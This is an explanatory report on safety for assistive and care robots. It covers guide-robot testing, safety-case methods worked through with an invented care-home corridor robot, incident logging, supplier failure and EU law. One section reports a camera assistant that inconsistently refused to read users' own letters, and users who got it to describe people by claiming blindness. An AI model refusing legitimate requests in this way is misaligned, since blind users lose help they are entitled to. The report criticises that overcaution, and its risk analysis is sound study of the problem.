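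*GuideNav* (2025) tested its robot in a field study with three experienced guide-dog handlers and in a standard guide-dog assessment, with one professional trainer blindfolded as the user and another as the examiner. Any maker could use the same kind of assessment, since guide-dog schools already know what a safe guide must do. For example, a guide dog must refuse an order to walk into traffic, so a robot that obeys every command would fail that requirement.

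A robot can do more than a cane, but it can also fail in more ways. A cane is cheap, needs no battery and detects obstacles by touch, but it cannot find a door across a lobby and misses branches at head height. A robot could help with both, but if it stops working halfway across a road, its user is stranded in traffic. Users should carry a cane even when a robot is guiding them.

### When the assistant refuses

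In the 2026 diary study, the app sensibly refused some requests because the photograph did not contain the answer. It refused others because of their subject, but did so inconsistently. It would not read names or addresses in some users' correspondence, but it read out other users' salary details and the full names on their medical labels. The researchers had given GPT-4o no rules about sensitive content, so the inconsistency came from the model, and a user could not have predicted it.

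Developers have good reasons to make camera assistants withhold some information. An app that names strangers from their faces would help stalkers, and the strangers have not agreed to be identified. A description of someone's age or ethnicity may be wrong, and the user may repeat it to that person. When an app reads out information about a medicine, one wrong digit can put somebody in hospital, and the user is unlikely to notice the error.

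Sighted people can see who is smiling at them and read their own prescriptions without a company's permission. When an app refuses to read a letter, a blind person has to show it to a stranger, wait for help or guess. ChatGPT suggested that one of Chang and colleagues' participants ask someone nearby, and she said a blind person might feel dismissed by such advice. Refusals may also protect bystanders less than they appear to. Another participant had learned that models would describe people if he first said he was blind, and a sighted person could make the same claim.

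In the earlier example, if all 100 labels were on medicines, a complete ban on reading them would prevent three unnoticed errors but withhold 95 correct answers. The ban would be worthwhile only if people then did something safer. Asking a pharmacist is probably safer, but relying on memory and the feel of the bottle may not be. Adults who understand the danger can also reasonably accept a risk to themselves, as users of feeding robots do, but only if the app reports how often it misreads a dose.

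An assistant can usually help while taking account of what could go wrong. With a medicine, it can read the label word for word, say which characters are unclear, ask for a second picture and offer to call a volunteer. With a photograph of people, it can describe expressions and clothing without naming a stranger. It can also read users' own names on their post, since refusing to do so protects nobody.

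## How a safety case is built for a care robot

Care-home residents rarely get to decide whether a robot patrols their corridor, so somebody else has to show that it is safe enough for them. The established way to do this is with a safety case, an argument in which evidence has to support each step.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. They later spread to offshore oil, the railways and, after the Grenfell Tower fire, high-rise housing. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show how it meets that goal. This suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, but it means the company selling the machine writes the argument that it is safe.

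### Risk management and York's guidance

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, because the standard does not set a limit. The maker then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduces any risk that is too high. The standard ranks safer design as the best way to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures such as guards or alarms, and then by warnings or training. Finally, the maker judges the risk that remains and keeps collecting information after the sale.

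The University of York publishes free guidance on building the safety argument. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole machine in the place where it works. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component, such as the software that detects people. The AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for one component of a car's pedestrian-braking system.

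York's 2025 work combines these two methods with an ethical argument and a separate argument about any general-purpose model inside the system. It aims to trace each danger to patients back to the part of the software that could cause it. Habli and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in dose can harm patients with sepsis. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, while the program recommended them in 35%. After the developers changed its inputs, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, the figure fell to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so a hospital would need a further safeguard.

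Language models fit these methods less well. AMLAS focuses on components that learn from labelled examples before they are put into use, such as a person detector, where each test image either contains a person or does not. An open conversation has no complete list of right answers, and the robot's maker usually rents the model from another company. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods. York's 2025 work includes a template for safety arguments about such models, but the research behind it is at an early stage. For now, the safest plan is to make the robot's safety depend on the language model as little as possible.

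### An invented robot for one corridor

This example is invented, including its numbers. A company sells a talking, wheeled robot that is 1.2 metres tall and weighs 25 kilograms. A care home with 30 residents wants it to patrol the ground-floor corridor from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., remind residents to drink, and call staff when somebody needs help.

The first document states the intended use and specifies that the robot will not enter bedrooms, carry anything, give health advice or replace the call buttons. The maker also has to consider foreseeable misuse. Residents will lean on the robot, visiting children will try to ride it, and busy staff may check the corridor less often because the robot is there.

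The next step is to define the robot's operating limits, which SACE calls the operational domain model. The hard part is choosing the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose limits mention "doors", which is too vague because some sensors cannot detect see-through ones. For a care robot, "residents" is also too vague, because a resident may be standing with a walking frame, sitting in a wheelchair or lying on the floor after a fall. A laser scanner mounted 40 centimetres above the floor could miss the resident lying there, who most needs the robot's help.

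SACE also requires an argument for what the robot does outside the limits. A robot that stops when the fire alarm sounds may block the way out, so this one has to roll into a marked bay and stay there. The home has to test this in a fire drill with wheelchairs in the corridor.

### Four hazards

SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. For example, the robot reaches a corner as a resident with a walking frame comes the other way, and the robot keeps its speed. A team can set up and repeat this scenario, whereas "collision" is too general to test. To find such scenarios, the team can walk the corridor with carers, residents and a physiotherapist, and consult the list of hazards in ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

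| Hazard | Example | Severity | Likelihood without controls | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The robot meets a resident with a walking frame at a corner | Serious: a broken hip | One serious injury in about 3 years | Low speed, soft bumper, scanner near the floor |
| Harmful advice | The robot urges a drink on a resident with heart failure whose fluids a doctor has restricted | Serious: breathlessness, a hospital stay | 66 wrong reminders a year | Silence unless a tag permits a reminder, fixed wording |
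| Missed call for help | A resident calls out in a slurred voice and the robot passes by | Serious or fatal | 146 missed calls a year | Staff rounds continue as before |
| Private conversation recorded | The robot stores a resident's talk with her daughter about her will | Moderate: distress, possible loss of money | Daily | Sound stays on the robot and is soon deleted |

#### Collision

ISO 14971's guidance splits the likelihood of harm into two parts: the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose the robot passes somebody 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. If it touches a person once in 1,000 passes, and one touch in 200 causes a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries a year is

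73,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 ≈ 0.37

or one in just under three years. The maker and the home had agreed to accept no more than one in 100 years.

Risk reduction starts with a safer design. Lowering the robot's speed from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 3.1 to 1.1 joules, below the 1.6 joules implied by the factory limit for a bump to the chest. Suppose that, with the lower speed, the bumper and the extra scanner, the robot touches someone once in 20,000 passes and one touch in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries per robot then falls to about 0.004 a year, or one in roughly 270 years. That meets the agreed limit, but a company with 500 such robots should still expect about two serious injuries a year.

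Under the rule of three, the maker needs 60,000 passes without a touch, or 300 days of patrols, to support the claim of one touch in 20,000 passes. The maker can run most of these passes with moving dummies in an empty corridor. Supervised patrols with real residents would then show whether residents behave like the dummies.

#### Harmful advice

In the original design, a camera identified each resident by face and the robot looked up whether to offer a reminder. Three of the 30 residents are on restricted fluids, and each meets the robot six times a day. If the camera mistakes them for somebody else 1% of the time, they get about 66 wrong reminders a year between them.

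With the new design, the robot no longer needs to recognise anyone. A nurse gives a radio tag to each resident who can safely be reminded to drink, and the robot mentions drinking only when it detects a tag. If a resident loses their tag, they get no reminder, which matters little because staff offer drinks anyway.

However, a tag can be out of date. Suppose that doctors impose ten new fluid restrictions a year and staff take two days to remove each tag. At six reminders a day, that makes

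10 × 2 × 6 = 120

wrong reminders a year, almost twice as many as the face recognition would have caused. If the nurse removes the tag within an hour of recording the restriction, the number falls to about five. The most useful safety measure here is therefore a change in the home's paperwork, which no test of the robot's software would have suggested.

The language model is a separate source of bad advice. If a resident asks whether she may have another cup of tea, the model's friendly reply will probably be yes. The robot therefore uses a fixed sentence for reminders, and a filter passes any question about drink, food or medicine to a nurse. If 3,000 varied test questions produced no harmful answers, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

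#### Missed call

Suppose that residents call for help in the corridor twice a day when no carer is near, and the robot misses one call in five. That makes 146 missed calls a year. Before the robot came, all these residents had to wait for a carer's next round. If rounds take place every 30 minutes, the average wait is 15 minutes. A robot that brings help within a minute for four calls in five cuts the average to

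0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 minutes

Staff may come to trust the robot and make their rounds only every two hours. The average wait would then be 12.8 minutes, slightly shorter than before. But the residents whose calls the robot misses would wait an hour on average, four times as long as they used to. These would often be the same people, because the robot is most likely to miss a slurred or quiet voice. The safety case therefore has to require the home to keep its half-hourly rounds and to test the robot with voices like those of its residents.

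A limit on missed calls also needs a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, the maker could meet it by having the robot call staff whenever someone coughs. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires with both limits. It must identify 95% of the active fires it captures and raise no more false alarms than the existing service.

#### Private conversation

A robot that listens for calls also hears everything else, which can intrude on the user's privacy. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a team that follows only this standard could overlook privacy. York's ethical argument covers it, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot's designers have to consider the user's privacy and dignity as well as the risk of injury.

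The corridor robot analyses sound on board and deletes it after ten seconds, which makes missed calls harder to investigate. Keeping all the sound would be far too intrusive, so it is better to stage calls regularly with volunteers and count how many the robot detects.

### The argument and its weakest points

The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for everyone who uses this corridor. It rests on six smaller claims.

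| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is good enough | People with different knowledge of the corridor searched for hazards | Records of the walks, reports from other homes | Nobody can list a hazard that nobody imagined |
| Collisions rarely cause injury | The robot is slow and soft, and detects people | Force measurements, 60,000 test passes | Dummies do not stumble or grab the robot |
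| The robot does not urge drinks on the wrong resident | It needs a tag and uses fixed wording | Tag checks, 3,000 test questions | Staff may forget to remove a tag |
| Missed calls leave nobody worse off | Staff rounds continue | Records of rounds, staged calls | Staff may relax once they trust the robot |
| Private talk stays private | Sound does not leave the robot | Inspection of its storage and network traffic | A software update could change this |
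| The robot is safe outside its limits | It parks in a marked bay | Fire drills | The robot has to recognise that it is outside them |

The claim about missed calls is the weakest of the six because it depends on people behaving the same way for years. *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes tests of TORTUS, a tool that drafts notes of medical consultations and had a precision of 0.989 in real use. Clinicians and other experts at a workshop pointed out that users may check such a tool less carefully as they get used to it being right. The carers in the corridor would have the same reason to become less vigilant.

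York's ethical argument also covers whether any group bears the risks without sharing the benefits. A resident with severe dysarthria shares the corridor with the robot and its microphone like everyone else, but the robot may rarely detect her calls. If staged calls confirm this, the home should give her an alternative that works, such as a wearable button, before the robot enters service.

### Who signs

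Somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The maker's safety lead signs to confirm that the tests support the claims about the robot. The home's manager signs to confirm that staff will keep up the rounds and the tags, because the maker cannot promise this for them. A senior nurse signs off the rules for drinking reminders. In England, two NHS standards divide responsibility for health software in a similar way. DCB0129 requires a clinical safety case from the maker, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation that uses the software. Both require a registered clinician to oversee the work.

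A signature on the safety case means little if the signer could not have refused. The nurse should be able to stop the drinking reminders without asking the manager who bought the robot. Residents and their families should see a short version of the safety case, including its weakest points, before the robot's first patrol, although residents do not sign for the home's risk.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

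In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that many people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case gave them little reason to look for the fault that caused the fire.

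Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this weakness is built into the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. Habli and colleagues support safety cases, but accept that the cases can turn into bureaucracy and that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

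Teams usually build disagreement into the process. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. Its developers held two workshops in which people from Britain's defence ministry and experts from the United States and Germany challenged the arguments. For the corridor robot, a defeater might be that every test dummy wore trousers, while several residents wear long dressing gowns that could hide a foot from the scanner. The team must then test the robot with dressing gowns or record that the claim does not cover them.

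An independent reviewer should add defeaters of their own, and the maker should be required to record every result that counts against the case, including failed tests that it later passed. The reviewer's fee must not depend on their conclusion. These measures are sensible, although nobody has shown how much they help. A buyer can get a rough idea of whether the safety case influenced the design by asking what the maker changed because of it. If nothing changed, the maker probably wrote the case after finishing the robot.

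### Logs, near misses and triggers

SACE covers only the work before launch, but tests cannot settle everything in advance. For example, one of TORTUS's two safeguards removed invented content and worked both in tests and in real use. The other, a guardrail against manipulative instructions, greatly reduced out-of-scope answers in tests but had no significant effect in real use. According to MHRA, this was because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool.

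The corridor robot should log its software version and every bumper contact, emergency stop, reminder and call to staff, including how long staff took to arrive. It cannot log a call it did not detect, so staff have to report each time they find someone in need whom the robot had passed. They should also report near misses, such as a resident who steps back from the robot and nearly falls. They will only do this if reporting takes less than a minute and nobody is blamed.

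The home and the maker should agree in advance which events will stop the robot. Some need only happen once, such as a serious injury or a drinking reminder to a resident on restricted fluids. For lesser events, the safety case supplies the threshold. It predicts about four touches a year, or 0.3 a month. If touches are independent, the chance of two or more in a month is

1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 3.7%

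which would happen by luck about once in two years. The chance of three or more is about 0.4%, or once in 23 years. Two touches in a month should therefore start an investigation, and three should take the robot out of the corridor until the maker can explain them.

### Re-testing after an update

If the supplier replaces the language model, the maker has to repeat the 3,000 test questions. Software can do this within hours, but clinicians should check a sample of the results because the MHRA found that using one language model to judge another is not enough on its own. The maker can repeat the staged calls cheaply by playing recordings of many different voices through a loudspeaker in the corridor. The new version can then run for two weeks alongside the old one without controlling the robot, while engineers compare what each would have done.

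A change plan sets out these steps in advance. NHS England's plan for a tool that summarises hospital stays covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. For each, it specifies what can trigger the change, what evidence the team needs and who must approve it. If a new version misses a threshold, the change does not go ahead. For the corridor robot, the plan should also let the home return to the previous version the same day.

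Some important changes do not involve the software. The MHRA gives the example of a tool for assessing skin cancer, which may become riskier if clinicians stop confirming its results. In the care home, a new carpet, a smaller team of carers or a new resident with Parkinson's disease could each put the robot outside the conditions in its safety case. The manager needs a short list of such changes and must be required to tell the maker when one occurs.

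### When the supplier fails

In December 2024 Embodied, the Californian maker of the children's robot Moxie, told customers that it was closing and expected all its robots to stop working, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). A funding round had fallen through. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so it would stop within days, and only customers who had bought one in the past 30 days would get a refund (International Business Times' *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend*). Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that Embodied designed Moxie with autistic children in mind. A sudden loss of routine can be especially hard for them.

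Embodied later released software that lets owners run Moxie from their own computer. This saved some of the robots, but using the software took technical skill that many parents lack, and the company had to write it while running out of money. A supplier should have such software ready before it sells the first robot.

The corridor robot's safety functions have to work without the maker's servers. The robot should avoid collisions and detect calls using its own software and hardware, and send alerts over the home's own network. Its conversation feature can stop safely, but some residents will miss it, so staff need to know how to explain its absence. If the robot itself stops communicating, staff should receive an alarm warning them that it is no longer detecting calls. The home can test this by disconnecting the robot from the internet for one day each year.

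A contract can require months of notice, but a bankrupt supplier may be unable to give it. The home's best protection is therefore being able to manage without the robot on any day. The half-hourly rounds, which are needed anyway for residents whose calls the robot misses, would also protect everyone if the supplier failed.

### What European law demands

No EU law requires a safety case by name, but those that apply to care robots each require a file of risk assessments, test results and technical documents, which a maker could organise as a safety case.

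From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on machine safety. Before selling the corridor robot, its maker will have to assess and reduce the robot's risks, including those from changes in its behaviour over time. An outside body will have to check safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. A person detector that stops learning before the sale may not count as self-evolving.

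The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight, logging and monitoring after the sale. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. According to National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, including some uses in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

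The same regulation removes machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP, makers should then need one assessment of the whole machine instead of two. Until then, the corridor robot can go on sale without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

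Even after that date, the requirements will apply mainly to the robot's safety components. The regulation defines these as parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or parts whose failure endangers people. The person detector clearly qualifies. The drinking reminders look more like user assistance, which the regulation's introduction says is not a safety function. But a wrong reminder could put a resident in hospital, so the maker and the authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the reminders qualify.

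The postponement also gives companies a reason to sell early. A company that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before its deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from improving old products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

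### Products sold as wellness or education

Medical device rules are stricter than those for ordinary machines, but whether they apply depends largely on the maker's claims, as with mental health chatbots. The corridor robot is probably a medical device if its maker advertises it as preventing dehydration in patients with kidney disease, but it may not be if the maker says only that it encourages healthy habits.

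A language model can also cross this line even if nobody intends it to. The MHRA reports that TORTUS showed signs of working outside its stated purpose in about 39% of real consultation notes without its guardrails, and in 20% with them. A disclaimer does not prevent this. If a resident asks the corridor robot why her ankles are swollen and it suggests heart failure, that is close to a diagnosis. But the MHRA has no authority over products that do not qualify as medical devices.

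Education has a similar gap. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide on admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned or watch for cheating in tests. A robot tutor that marks answers and chooses the next exercise may qualify, while one that only chats about history probably does not, even though it can mislead a child just as easily. England's product standards for schools would cover both robots, but they are only guidance. California's audits of companion chatbots do not start until 2029.

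The AI Act also includes a duty that applies more widely. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a resident with dementia.

### Who must report an incident

| Product | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device in the EU | The maker | Serious incidents, within 15 days, or 10 if somebody dies |
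| Medical device in the United States | The maker, and hospitals and nursing homes | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Consumer product in the EU, such as a toy | The maker | Accidents that cause death or serious harm to health |
| High-risk AI in education in the EU | The provider, from December 2027 | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights |
| Machine with high-risk AI in the EU | The maker, by August 2028 | Serious incidents, under rules that the Commission has yet to write |
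| Wellness app or robot tutor outside these groups | Usually nobody | Nothing |

Almost all these reporting duties apply only after someone has been seriously harmed. Hardly anyone has to report a near miss, a wrong drinking reminder that a carer noticed in time, or a robot frightening a child. These events are far more common than serious injuries, and reporting them would give other homes and schools the earliest warning.

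Care homes often have separate reporting duties. In England, a home must tell its inspector, the Care Quality Commission, when a resident suffers a serious injury. But the Commission regulates care rather than robots, and the robot's maker may never hear of the injury, so the same accident could happen in another home that uses the same robot.

The EU's new rules for machines may still leave makers unaware of accidents they would have to report. The EU has told the Commission to carry over the AI Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting by makers, but its list leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to tell the provider about serious incidents. A care home can fix this in the purchase contract by promising to tell the maker about every injury and near miss, and by requiring the maker to pass on what it learns from other homes.
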